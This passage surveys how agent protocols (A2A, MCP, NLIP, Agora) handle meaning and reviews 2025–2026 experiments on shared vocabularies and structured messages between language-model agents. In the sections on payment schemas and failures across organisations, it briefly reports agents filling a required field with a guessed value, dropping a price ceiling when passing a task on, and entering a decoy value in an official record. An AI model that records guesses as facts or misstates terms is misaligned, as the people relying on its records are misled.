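Agent2Agent (A2A) is a protocol that lets one agent delegate work to another. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) reports that Google released the protocol in April 2025, that more than 150 organisations support it, and that its developers froze version 1.0 in March 2026. A2A treats agents as opaque. A client can read another agent's public description and follow the progress of the task it delegated, but it cannot see the other agent's model, memory, tools or plans.

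In an example from A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, a client sends this message:

```
{
  "message": {
    "role": "ROLE_USER",
    "parts": [{"text": "Book me a flight"}],
    "messageId": "msg-1"
  }
}
```

The agent pauses the task and asks where the client wants to fly from and to. The client answers San Francisco to New York. The table shows which parts of such an exchange the protocol defines and which it leaves to the agents.

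| Part of the exchange | What A2A defines | What A2A leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| `ROLE_USER` | The message comes from the client | Whether the client acts for a person, a company or another agent |
| `messageId` | A unique identifier that the sender creates | Nothing |
| `text` | The content is a string | What the words mean |
| "Book me a flight" | Nothing | The route, the date, the price limit, and whether to pay or only reserve |
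| `TASK_STATE_INPUT_REQUIRED`, in the reply | The task is waiting for the client | Which details the agent must ask for |
| `taskId`, in the client's answer | The answer belongs to the same task | Nothing |
| `TASK_STATE_COMPLETED`, at the end | The task is over and accepts no more messages | Whether the agent booked the right flight |

The example ends before anyone mentions a date, an airport or a price. An agent using a good model would probably request these details next. A2A defines a state for such requests but doesn't specify when an agent must make them.

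FIPA made the message type mandatory and the ontology optional. According to the field list in Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, an A2A message has no field for either, and only the identifier, the role and the content are mandatory. If a seller's agent sends "100 dollars", the buyer has to work out from the words and the context whether the offer is binding.

A2A's nearest equivalent to the ontology parameter is the *extension*, a web address that identifies a type of additional data. For instance, a client looking for nearby restaurants can attach its latitude and longitude under a geolocation extension. If an agent marks an extension as required, it must return an error when a client requests a version the agent does not support. FIPA attached no rule this strict to the name of an ontology. But extensions are optional by default, and an agent should carry on without an optional one that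 it does not support. A buyer that used an optional extension to ask for prices with tax might therefore receive a price without tax, and would have to check whether the reply listed the extension.

A client can also send a schema for the answer it wants. In another example from the specification, a client asks for its open IT tickets as a list in which every ticket has a number and a description. The schema ensures that the client can read the list, but it does not specify whether a ticket still counts as open when the technician has finished and is waiting for the user to confirm.

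A2A is much stricter about its own terms. Timestamps must be in Coordinated Universal Time, while the text of a message may contain "next Tuesday". Clients must also give the protocol version with every request, and an agent that does not support that version returns an error. Version 1.0 changed so many fields that Ghumare considers nearly all the guides from 2025 wrong, and a model may have learned the old field names from those guides. The version error reveals this mismatch. But the word "flight" has no version number, so if an airline starts to sell a coach journey under a flight number, no agent receives an error.

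The three layers of the A2A specification cover the data model, the operations, and the ways to carry them over the web. They are not the communication, syntactic and semantic layers that Yuan and colleagues describe. Yuan and colleagues also credit A2A with support for clarification, which is fair if they mean the paused state rather than a shared definition of a flight.

### Tools with a name and a description

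Each tool in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), such as the seller's tool for sending a quotation, has a name, a description and a schema for its inputs. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the July 2026 release, also allows a schema for the outputs.

A tool's name has meaning only within the server that offers it. Two servers may both have a tool called `search`, and a program that connects to both should add a prefix to tell them apart. The server's own name is not a reliable prefix, because it may not be unique either.

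Schemas control the form of the data, and descriptions give most of its meaning. For example, the specification includes a weather tool whose output must contain a number called `temperature`, but the unit, Celsius, appears only in the description. If a server returned 72 instead of the sample response of 22.5, roughly the same temperature in Fahrenheit, the response would still match the schema. A developer could add a maximum of 60 to the schema, which would reject the 72 but accept a reading of 50 degrees Fahrenheit.

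When a call fails, the server should explain the error in words that the model can use to correct itself. In the specification's example, the server rejects a departure date because it is in the past and gives the current date as "08/08/2025", which is 8 August in both American and British order. The day before would be "08/07/2025" in American order, which a British reader would take for 8 July.

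The July version makes some meanings easier to state. According to the list of changes from Model Context Protocol (2026), a schema may now use any keyword of JSON Schema 2020-12, the current version of the schema language. These keywords can express conditions, so a seller's tool can require the number of pieces whenever the sale unit is a box. The cartridge buyer who received ten boxes needed that number.

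A server can also return a result marked `input_required`, with a question and a schema for the answer. The client then repeats the call with the answer attached. In April 2026, Yuan and colleagues did not credit MCP with supporting clarification, although servers had been able to ask users for input since the June 2025 version. MCP supports such questions only from the server's side. A booking tool can request a missing date, but the protocol has no request that lets the client ask the server what a word in a description means.

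The main changes in the release announced by Model Context Protocol (2026) concern routing, caching, authorisation and the removal of sessions, not shared vocabulary. Without sessions, each request carries its own protocol version and client details, and a shopping server can no longer rely on the connection to remember a customer's basket. It has to return an identifier for the basket, which the model includes in later calls. The developers found that this works better than hidden state because the model can see the identifier. The same reasoning would apply to a definition of "price", but MCP has no standard place for one.

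### An envelope for natural language

On 10 December 2025, the standards body Ecma International (2025) published five standards and a technical report for the Natural Language Interaction Protocol (NLIP). It presented NLIP as a universal message envelope that could replace hard-coded programming interfaces between agents from different organisations. The core standard is *Natural Language Interaction Protocol (NLIP)* (Ecma International, 2025), and the other four cover security and three ways of carrying messages.

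An NLIP message consists of sub-messages, each with a format, a subformat, content and a label (Ecma International committee slides, *Natural Language Interaction Protocol*, 2026). A request for a flight could be a sub-message with the format "text" and the subformat "English". KQML and FIPA messages also had a field for the content language, but they had another for the ontology.

This omission makes sense for NLIP's purpose. A person who talks to an airline's agent does not name an ontology first, and a protocol that required one would exclude most of its users. That reason does not apply when two companies' agents agree on a contract in English.

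### Letting the models work it out

The best case against a shared ontology is that models can now agree on meanings when they need them. Nobody has to foresee every term, no committee has to approve it, and agents that meet once don't have to prepare for hundreds of exchanges. Agora, a protocol that Samuele Marro and colleagues proposed in 2024, follows this idea. As Yuan and colleagues describe the protocol, a buyer and a seller of cartridges might use it like this:

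1. The buyer's agent asks for a price in English.
2. The two models discuss what the answer should contain until they agree on an amount in cents, a currency, a sale unit and whether tax is included.
3. They record this in a *protocol document*, a plain text identified by a hash. A hash is a short code calculated from the text, so any change to the text produces a different code.
4. Each agent's model writes a small program, called a routine, that handles such messages.
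5. Later messages carry the hash and the data, and the routines process them without using a model.
6. If a message does not fit the document or a routine fails, the agents go back to English.

Agents can pass these documents on, so a newcomer can adopt an existing one without negotiating. In demonstrations, the share of messages that needed a model fell as agents reused documents, and costs fell with it. Suppose an exchange in English takes two model calls, one on each side, while agreeing on a document and writing the routines takes twenty. After ten exchanges, the document has saved as many calls as it took to set up. That setup is far less work than the months that people spent on the ontologies in the ONTOCOM sample.

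But agents that use Agora still rely on a shared ontology, because the protocol document is an explicit ontology that defines fields, units and conditions. Agora changes who writes the ontology and when. Identifying the document by its hash also solves a problem that FIPA left open, where two services could register different ontologies under the same name.

The approach is weakest at the fourth step, because each agent writes its own routine from the same text. If the document contains only "price, in cents", the buyer's model may write a routine that treats the price as the full charge, while the seller's routine adds tax to the invoice. Both messages fit the document and neither routine fails, so the agents never return to English. Yuan and colleagues gave Agora and only one other protocol full marks for clarification, context and verification. For verification, the document would need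 to include test cases, such as an order for ten cartridges with the exact charge, so that each agent could test its routine before using it.

### A layer for agreeing on meaning

Fleming and colleagues disagree, arguing that A2A, MCP and NLIP standardise only the message format and that this is mistaken for agreement on meaning. An agent can ask what an ambiguous request means, but each turn requires another model call. They propose two new layers above HTTP, one that standardises message types and patterns of interaction and another that requires agents to agree on a *shared context* before they start work.

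A shared context is a machine-readable definition of the concepts, tasks and parameters in a subject, with a version number. One agent lists the contexts it supports, the other picks one, and the first confirms the choice. Software then checks every message against that context. If the travel context requires a code for the destination airport and the request contains only "New York", the software sends back a query about that parameter instead of leaving the model to choose an airport.

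Fleming and colleagues overstate the novelty of this capability when they say that no current protocol offers it. Agora already lets agents negotiate a document and fix it with a hash, and A2A agents can declare versioned extensions for clients to select. FIPA had designed its Ontology Agent partly for the same purpose. The proposal adds an obligation to check the content before the task begins.

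They tested the checking on two collections of requests. One consists of general questions, some of which have several possible readings. The other consists of requests for flights, which they classed as ambiguous if the choice of airline was still unresolved once the other details were clear. A model either guessed, decided for itself whether to ask a question in English, or compared the request with a schema that listed the possible values. These are the results for Claude Sonnet, with the average number of model calls in brackets:

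| Requests | Number | Guess | Ask in English | Use the schema |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous questions | 1,172 | 35% (1.00) | 44% (1.10) | 52% (2.00) |
| Unambiguous questions | 830 | 69% (1.00) | 73% (1.01) | 69% (1.00) |
| Ambiguous flight requests | 57 | 0% (1.00) | 67% (2.93) | 72% (1.00) |
| Other flight requests | 273 | 23% (1.00) | 33% (1.96) | 66% (1.00) |

The schema did clearly better than guessing on ambiguous requests, but its lead over asking a question in English was smaller. On the 57 ambiguous flight requests, that lead was about three requests in a single run, although the schema needed only a third as many model calls.

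Sonnet averaged 1.10 calls on the ambiguous general questions. Every question to the user adds at least one call, so it asked about at most one in ten of them. With flights, it asked nearly every time. Models seem to notice readily that a detail is missing, but they often fail to notice that a complete sentence has two readings. The seller's "100 dollars" can be read with or without tax, so under Agora's approach the buyer's model may never ask which is meant.

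Fleming and colleagues then removed the list of possible values. On a sample of the ambiguous general questions, accuracy fell from 51 to 35 per cent, almost as low as guessing. On the ambiguous flight requests, it stayed at 72 per cent. A developer who only wants the agent to notice missing details therefore gains little accuracy from the list. The list helps when a phrase has several meanings, but someone must list those meanings beforehand. For example, a travel context with no entry for baggage would not prompt the agent to ask whether the fare includes a suitcase.

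The experiment has other limits. A program that always knew what was right answered the questions, whereas a real client might be confused too. No two agents negotiated a context, so the most distinctive part of the proposal is untested. It is also unclear what happens when two agents have no context in common, the problem most research on differing ontologies set out to solve.

### Strict schemas for payments

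A third position accepts ordinary language for most of a conversation and requires shared definitions only where a mistake would have serious consequences. Commerce protocols follow this pattern. A customer can describe a holiday in any words, and can ask for a "charming" hotel without an agreed definition of "charming", but the Universal Commerce Protocol requires the checkout amount to be in cents. Only a few terms need shared definitions, and merchants and banks have used most of them for a long time.

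This seems the best of the three for agents that spend money, because it focuses the effort where losses occur. It also works within existing protocols, since a payment schema can be an A2A extension that the seller marks as required, or the input schema of an MCP tool.

Language models create a new difficulty, however, because they may guess the value of a mandatory field when they don't know it. Suppose the schema requires every seller to state whether its price includes tax, but one seller's developer never told the model. The model has to fill in the field to send a valid quotation, so it enters "true" because most shop prices include tax. This seller's price excludes it, so the buyer now has a false statement that looks official instead of a price of uncertain meaning. The value should come from the seller's billing software, and the schema should allow "unknown" wherever that is a possible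 answer.

Stakes can also be high when no money changes hands. *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (Kang and Diponegoro, 2026) considered agents that make decisions as a group, such as whether a planned computer system complies with security rules. It checked five protocols for six functions: membership, structured debate, voting, recording dissent, referring a decision to a person, and keeping an audit trail. Each protocol received two points for fully supporting a function and one for partly supporting it, for a maximum of 12. MCP and A2A each scored 1, and the highest score was 2. None defined voting or a record of dissent.

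Agents can still put a vote into an ordinary A2A message, but the protocol cannot interpret or check it. In the paper's example, an agent votes −0.6 on a scale from opposition to support. If one agent uses −0.6 for mild opposition and another for 60 per cent certainty that the proposal is wrong, their average is meaningless. Kang and Diponegoro pointed out that an A2A extension could define such terms, but that nobody had written one as of June 2026. An extension of this kind would address how groups decide, but it would not give agents a common meaning for "encrypted" or "compliant", the words they would be voting about.

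### Lists of skills and company definitions

Before an agent can delegate a task, it has to find a suitable partner. An A2A agent publishes a card that lists its skills, each with a name, a description and tags. The tags are free text, so one agent may use "flights" and another "air-travel". A language model can match these tags, whereas Paolucci and colleagues needed a hierarchy of classes to make this kind of match. The model also has to deal with advertising in the cards, whose sample requests Ghumare compares to "product copy".

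AGNTCY, a project that Cisco started and the Linux Foundation now hosts, uses a common scheme instead. Its Open Agent Schema Framework describes an agent's abilities, inputs and outputs in a standard format that programs can search. A fixed list of skills is useful even to agents that can read, because it reduces how much they have to read. If a directory holds 10,000 cards of 300 words each, a model would have to read three million words to compare them all. A search by skill might leave 50 cards, or 15,000 words. The list helps a client find an agent that books flights, but it doesn't specify whether "book" includes payment.

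(Fleming and colleagues also work at Cisco, two of them in the division that started AGNTCY, so their case for a shared context is not entirely disinterested.)

Inside a company, the problem is often jargon. Suppose a customer orders goods for 1,000 dollars in March, and in April the company ships them and refunds 200 dollars. The sales department counts revenue when an order arrives and ignores refunds, so it reports 1,000 dollars for March. The finance department counts revenue when goods ship and subtracts refunds, so it reports 800 dollars for April. An agent that writes its own database queries has to choose between these rules, perhaps based on a column name.

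Many companies therefore keep one central definition of each such measure, in software known as a *semantic layer*. (This is unrelated to the semantic layers in Yuan's survey and Fleming's proposal.) The agent requests "revenue in April", and the software runs the approved calculation. This is more dependable than a definition in a prompt, because the agent does not have to apply the rule itself. The agent can still pick the wrong measure if a manager asks about "sales". The definition also applies only within the company, and a supplier's agent may legitimately calculate revenue by a different rule.

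### Do copies of one model share an ontology?

Agents that run on the same model have the same weights, so they have learned the same general use of every word. In a closed system with one model and one prompt, that is a good reason not to define ordinary terms.

It does not guarantee that two copies will interpret an ambiguous phrase in the same way. Models usually choose their words partly at random. Suppose that on a Sunday a model takes "next Tuesday" to mean the coming Tuesday in 70 per cent of cases and the one after in the rest. If two copies interpret the phrase independently, they agree with probability

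0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58

and misunderstand each other in the remaining 42 per cent of cases. If a different model chose the coming Tuesday only 40 per cent of the time, it would agree with the first with probability 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6, or 0.46. These figures are invented, but they suggest that running the same model helps less with the phrases that cause trouble than with those that everyone understands anyway. Writing the date as 2026-12-08 removes the problem for both pairs.

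Copies of a model also have different prompts, tools and histories. A buyer and a seller on the same model might define "price" identically if asked, while the seller's billing tool adds 20 per cent to every invoice. In Gruber's terms, commitment to an ontology depends on what the whole agent does, and the model is only one part of it.

Two copies of the same model may agree and both be wrong. If the model tends to take "New York" to mean Kennedy airport, a second copy that checks the booking will probably approve it, even if the traveller wanted Newark. Using a different model or asking the traveller would be a better check.

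Models also vary in how often they ask questions. In the experiment by Fleming and colleagues, Gemma, a smaller open model, averaged 1.31 calls on the ambiguous general questions, compared with Sonnet's 1.10, but it answered fewer of them correctly (28 per cent, against 44). The researchers tested each model separately, so the results do not show how well the two would understand each other.

New model versions cause a similar problem within one company. If the seller's developer replaces the model, the agent may interpret "next Tuesday" differently by default, even though every prompt, schema and line of code stays the same. Developers can compare two versions of a schema line by line, but to compare two models they have to run both on the same examples. The seller can do this before switching models. The buyer may never learn of the change, because an A2A agent card has a field for the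 agent's version but none for the model behind it.

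## Does a common vocabulary make language-model agents work together better?

Most arguments for and against a shared ontology for language-model agents rest on examples. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 provide some quantitative evidence, but most of them tested message formats rather than meanings.

### One task, three vocabularies

*Ontology-Governed Epistemic Authorization in Heterogeneous LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Shan, Zhang and Liu, 2026) reports the most direct test. The task was to choose a promoter, a stretch of DNA that controls how strongly a cell produces a protein. Each of 24 synthetic cases came with evidence on five attributes, such as toxicity and how much protein the cell has to make. The system had to turn the evidence into a shared record with one value for each attribute. Every run used the same model, Kimi. The researchers ran each case three times with a full vocabulary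 of permitted values, three times with a partial one and three times in free form.

| Vocabulary | State agreement | Schema violations | Consistency between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.989 | 0.000 | 0.958 |
| Partial | 0.925 | 0.400 | 1.000 |
| Free form | 0.772 | 0.961 | 0.833 |

*State agreement* is the share of the five attributes on which the shared state agreed, averaged over all runs. *Schema violations* are the share of attributes whose value broke the schema. *Consistency* is the share of the 24 cases in which all three runs produced an identical record.

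Each condition had 72 runs and 360 values. Agreement failed on 4 values with the full vocabulary, 27 with the partial one and 82 in free form. The difference is large, especially since a single model did all the work and one might expect it to choose the same words each time.

The zero in the first row is guaranteed by the design, because under the full vocabulary the system could record only permitted values. The 0.961 for free form looks worse than it is. If 96 per cent of the values broke the schema and 77 per cent agreed, at least 73 per cent did both. A record might contain "mildly toxic" where the schema has "low". Another language model could probably understand such a record, but a program that looks for the exact word "low" could not.

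Consistency differed little between the conditions. The partial vocabulary gave identical records in all 24 cases and the full one in 23. Even with perfect consistency, the system using the partial vocabulary failed to agree on 27 values.

### Agreement without correct decisions

The record was an intermediate step towards an action, and a written policy specified the right action for each combination of values. Shan and colleagues tested five ways to get from the evidence to the action. A language model chose the action in three of them, with 120 runs each, and a program chose it in the other two.

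| Who decides, and from what | Correct action | Too strong |
|---|---|---|
| Model, from the raw evidence | 25.8% | 55.0% |
| Model, from the structured record | 24.2% | 30.8% |
| Model, from the record and the policy | 100% | 0% |
| Program, from the record and the policy | 100% | 0% |
| The same program, with the record in a plain dictionary | 100% | 0% |

Without the policy, the structured record did not help the model find the correct action. The model got 29 of 120 right from the record and 31 from the raw evidence. But the record reduced the number of answers that were too strong from 66 to 37.

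The jump to 100 per cent is less surprising than it looks, because the policy defines what counts as correct, and a model that has never seen it has to guess the organisation's rule. Similarly, a buyer and a seller may agree that a cartridge costs 21 dollars before tax, but the buyer's agent may not know that its owner won't pay more than 20. A vocabulary can describe the offer, but somebody has to give the agent the spending limit separately.

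Shan and colleagues advise developers to have a program apply the policy instead of asking a model to do it. Their headline comparison is between the program and a model that lacked the policy, but the model that had the policy made no mistakes, and neither did the program. There may be good reasons to use a program, such as cost, but this experiment doesn't provide one.

In the last row, the researchers replaced their OWL ontology with a dictionary, a simple data structure that pairs each attribute with a value, and it worked just as well. This result was also guaranteed by the design, since the same rules ran on the same values. It still shows that the task needed only an agreed list of attributes and values, not inference from a class hierarchy. The ontology also recorded which agents could write to which part of the shared state. Software that enforced these permissions blocked all 72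 forbidden writes the researchers attempted, and without enforcement all 72 went through.

### Values for what nobody knows

A separate test in the same paper concerned security flaws. Three agents, running on Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi, read the same advisory about a flaw and filled in the same five fields. A policy then determined how urgently to install the patch. In one case, the agents reported these values for exploit maturity, a field for how far attacks on the flaw have developed:

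1. Two agents reported "confirmed" and one reported "unknown".
2. A majority vote recorded "confirmed".
3. The record now looked complete, so the policy ordered an immediate patch.

The researchers designed this case so that the evidence on exploit maturity conflicted and the right response was to abstain. Another merging rule marks any field on which the agents differ as "conflicting". Software then applies the policy with each permitted value for that field, and acts only if every value leads to the same action. Here the values led to different actions (an immediate patch, an urgent patch or monitoring only), so the system abstained.

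For this to work, the vocabulary has to include "unknown" and "conflicting" as values. If the third agent had been able only to leave the field blank or guess, the record would not have shown its doubt. The software treats the two values alike, since both leave every possibility open. The difference matters to the person who takes over, because an unknown value requires more evidence, while a conflicting one requires somebody to settle a dispute.

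The researchers replayed the agents' recorded answers for 36 cases under five merging rules. The system should have abstained in 12 of the cases and acted in the other 24.

| Merging rule | Acted when it should have abstained (of 12) | Acted when it should have (of 24) |
|---|---|---|
| Use one agent's record only | 3 | 19 |
| Majority vote | 1 | 20 |
| Record every disagreement as "conflicting" | 0 | 17 |
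| The last record to arrive replaces the others | 2 to 4 | 19 to 22 |
| A definite value overrides "unknown" | 6 | 21 |

Only the case above shows an advantage for recording disagreement over majority voting. Majority voting did slightly better overall, with 30 correct outcomes out of 36 against 29. The test therefore illustrates how a vote can hide a disagreement, but cannot establish how often this happens. Recording disagreement also does not help when all three agents make the same mistake, because there is no disagreement to record.

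Adding words to the vocabulary has no effect without rules for using them. In another test, half of 48 cases had no justified answer. A system that had the value "unknown" but no rule for using it answered all 48. With the rule, it answered the 24 that had a justified answer and abstained on the rest.

### Structured messages against free text

Other researchers have varied the form of the messages between agents. Bai and Shi (2026), in *MAS-PromptBench*, compared three forms. Agents wrote freely, filled a few prescribed slots in their own words, or filled slots in a JSON format, many of which accepted only values from a fixed list. The slots covered matters such as the agent's status, its evidence, its confidence and the next step. The tasks were programming problems and questions whose answers required evidence from several Wikipedia articles. The researchers tested four ways of organising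 the agents, and then let one of two programs, GEPA or MIPRO, improve the prompts. These are the average scores:

| Message form | Original prompts | After GEPA | After MIPRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | 21.1 | 22.8 | 21.3 |
| Slots in free text | 18.6 | 21.0 | 23.4 |
| JSON slots | 17.9 | 22.1 | 24.1 |

With the original prompts, agents did worse with structured messages than without them. Structured messages gained the most from better prompts, as Bai and Shi emphasise, but with GEPA they only caught up. With MIPRO they moved ahead by 23 points summed over the eight combinations of task and organisation, though 15 of those points came from one combination, in which agents that could all talk to each other answered the Wikipedia questions. Agents probably need prompts written for a structured format before it can help them.

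Differences of this size may also be noise. *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?* (2026) tested two designs for sharing information between agents against no sharing, using a customer service benchmark. Only 8 to 17 pairs of runs were informative, and the test detected no effect. The paper questions the small gains that other studies report for structured handoffs and shared memory.

The answer also depends on the model. *CypherMAS* (2026) measures how reliably agents route messages through networks of different shapes. Seven of eleven models had a higher average success rate with free text than with strict messages sent through tools, and four had a lower one. Free text raised the success rate of one small model, Qwen3.5-9B, from 0.01 to 0.48 on a star-shaped network, where a single request in plain language could carry the whole routing instruction. On a ring-shaped network, the small models'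 success rates stayed near zero with either format.

Free text did not consistently raise or lower the number of model calls. In a chain of agents, Qwen3.6-27B needed 549 calls with strict messages and 1,156 with free text, because wordy requests led agents to ask for confirmation again. GLM-5.2 needed 1,248 calls with strict messages and only 573 with free text.

With a compact common code, agents can sometimes share information without first asking what is needed. In *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026), one agent held a table and another needed a single entry from it, with a limit of 64 tokens on what they could send. When the first agent sent entries without knowing which one was needed, the answer was right in 74 of 100 cases. When the other agent asked first, all 100 were right. But when the researchers wrote the table in a denser notation, smaller tables fitted within the limit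 in full, and asking first brought no further benefit. Even then, an agent could receive the complete table and look up the wrong entry.

### What a schema costs the model

Writing a structured message in a fixed format can distract the model from the problem. The developer can ask for JSON in the prompt or enforce the format through *constrained decoding*, in which software blocks every token that would break the schema while the model writes.

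*The Format Tax* (2026) tested ten models and four formats. Structured output lowered accuracy for most combinations of open-weight model, task and format, and most of the loss came from requesting the format in the prompt. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found the opposite on three models. Asking for JSON changed accuracy by −5.7 to +3.4 points, while enforcing it lowered accuracy by 1.2 points on Qwen3-8B, 4.4 on gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 on Llama-3.1-8B. The disagreement may be due largely to Llama-3.1-8B, since the other two models lost no more from enforcement than some models lose from the request alone.

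Format requirements such as JSON lower the scores of stronger models less. In *Capacity, Not Format* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89 per cent with or without a JSON schema, while the smaller Claude Haiku lost 36 points on the same task. Haiku reached 80.7 per cent when a prose prompt gave it the same information, so the length of the instructions did not cause the drop. *The Format Tax* likewise found that recent closed models lost little. But even a strong model can lose points on hard enough problems. On competition mathematics, Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2 to 91.0 per cent with JSON.

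A five-point difference in accuracy matters more in a chain of agents than in a single agent. If four agents must each solve a problem of that difficulty, and their errors are independent, the chance that all four succeed is 0.962⁴, or 86 per cent, in free text and 0.910⁴, or 69 per cent, in JSON.

Most of this loss is avoidable, because a model can reason in ordinary prose and format its answer afterwards. *Constrained Decoding* (2026) describes two ways to do this. The model can write its reasoning and then a JSON answer in one reply, or a second step can convert a finished answer into JSON. *The Format Tax* found that reasoning before formatting recovered most of the lost accuracy. The receiving agent needs only the formatted answer, so agents can exchange structured messages without restricting how the sender reasons.

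Small models also make errors in the format itself. *MASLab* (2025) examined AgentVerse, a system in which a model first recruits a team of agents and must list them in a set format. With a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, format errors caused more than half of the failures on two of three test sets. Constrained decoding prevents these errors, but *The Constraint Tax* (2026) warns that the result can instead be a wrong answer in a valid schema. This is worse for the receiving agent, which would have noticed a broken message.

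### Tests of protocols measure speed

Studies that compare agent protocols mostly measure time and cost rather than shared meaning. *The Natural Language Interaction Protocol and Standard for AI Agents* (2026) reports that NLIP coordinated three customer-support agents 8.4 to 9.6 times faster than Google's A2A software on two computers, and about 4 times faster on a third. Most of the gap came from the time A2A took to open connections. *The Cost of a Hop* (2026) compares the transport overhead of the same two protocols, and *Empirical Comparison of Agent Communication Protocols for Task Orchestration* (2026) uses 30 standard queries to compare the speed, token use and cost of MCP, A2A and a mixture of the two.

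*ProtocolBench* (2025) also measures task success, and it covers Agora, whose agents write down what their messages mean. Agora was slower than A2A under heavy load. For agents within a single organisation, the paper recommends protocols with light message envelopes over those with more features for identity or negotiation. This is sensible for a closed system, where agents have little to negotiate. Testing Agora's main benefit would require agents that start out attaching different meanings to the same terms.

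### How often do agents misread a term?

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) examined 1,642 recorded runs and distinguished 14 kinds of failure. Misread terms are not among them, although they ought to appear in such a study if they were a common cause of failure. The closest kind is an agent's failure to ask for clarification, at 6.8 per cent. The researchers also concluded that better communication protocols are often not enough to prevent failures between agents.

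Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studied 3,211 debates between agents that ended in a wrong answer. In 94.9 per cent of them, the agents failed to recover from an earlier mistake, and in 83.4 per cent something went wrong in how they reached agreement. Agents often dropped a correct minority answer, as happened in the vote on the security flaw. Of the successful debates, 91 per cent also had at least one mistake, but the agents corrected them. Teams that ran on one model had fewer communication failures than mixed teams but more failures to recover from mistakes. That fits the idea that copies of a model communicate easily but miss the same mistakes.

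These figures do not prove that misreadings are rare. The researchers classified what they could see in the records, where a misread term usually looks like another kind of error. If a buyer's agent mistakes a pre-tax price for the full price, the record contains a wrong total, which an annotator would probably call a reasoning error or a missing check. The agents also had few chances to misread anything, because one team had written all the instructions in the same English.

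Agents that work for different people are better cases to study. In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) recorded more than 2,500 runs in which each agent had its own private documents and its own employer, in settings such as contract negotiation and legal work. The agent software came from several vendors and included Claude Code and Codex. Two of the 20 kinds of failure they identified resemble the problems of lacking a shared ontology. Agents changed the terms of a task when they passed it on, for example by dropping a price ceiling. They also filed conflicting records. In one security case, an agent named the affected computer correctly in its prose but entered a decoy in the field that counted.

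The protocol did not reconcile the two sides' records, so a fact could appear in the conversation and never reach the right field. Some agents reconciled the records themselves. One wrote that it was confirming the terms as it would file them, so that both copies would match line by line. Doing this takes little effort and would have exposed most of the misunderstandings about cartridges before anybody paid.

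Shekkizhar and colleagues also found no run in which an agent went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim. An agent that never checks such claims will not discover that it has misread one. Existing failure counts would therefore miss many cases of agents misreading terms, and how often this happens remains unknown.

### One name for two things

Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) counted one kind of misreading in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*. Four agents saved intermediate results in the same store, and each thought the store was its own. When the agents ran on the small model gpt-5-nano and chose their own names for these results, they often picked generic ones such as "calc" and "temp". In 76 cases an agent read a value that another agent had written. In 61 of those, the reader had earlier saved its own value under the same name, and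 the other agent had since overwritten it.

If anything, these agents had too much vocabulary in common. Copies of one model tend to choose the same word, and nothing indicated that "calc" already referred to another agent's calculation. In another version of the experiment, with different software and wording, only 18 of 615 such reads were of this kind, most of them using names from the task, such as "C_A". A developer can prevent the problem by giving each agent its own section of the store, or by requiring names that include the agent and the quantity. A list of approved words that included "calc" would still let two agents use it for different calculations.

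### What nobody has tested

In nearly all of these experiments, one team wrote every prompt, fixed the vocabulary in advance, and ended each run after a single task. Shan and colleagues used models from three companies in their security test, but gave them identical prompts and the same five fields. Shekkizhar and colleagues came closer to testing agents unfamiliar with each other, but did not vary whether the agents shared definitions. The evidence therefore comes mostly from closed systems, where FIPA never expected a written ontology to matter much.

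None of the tests changed the vocabulary halfway through, for instance by splitting "price" into "net price" and "gross price" for half of the agents. None ran long enough for a developer to leave or a company to replace its model. Unwritten assumptions caused trouble in older software in these situations, and language models may handle them better or worse.

A more telling experiment would have separate teams build buyers and sellers on different vendors' models, without talking to each other. Half of the pairs would receive a written definition of "price" and half would not. The researchers would count the orders in which the charge differed from what the buyer expected, then change one side's tax rule after a month and count again. If the definition cut such errors from 20 to 10 per cent of pairs, a conventional statistical test would need about 200 pairs in each half to detect the drop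 reliably, far more than the 36 cases in the security test.
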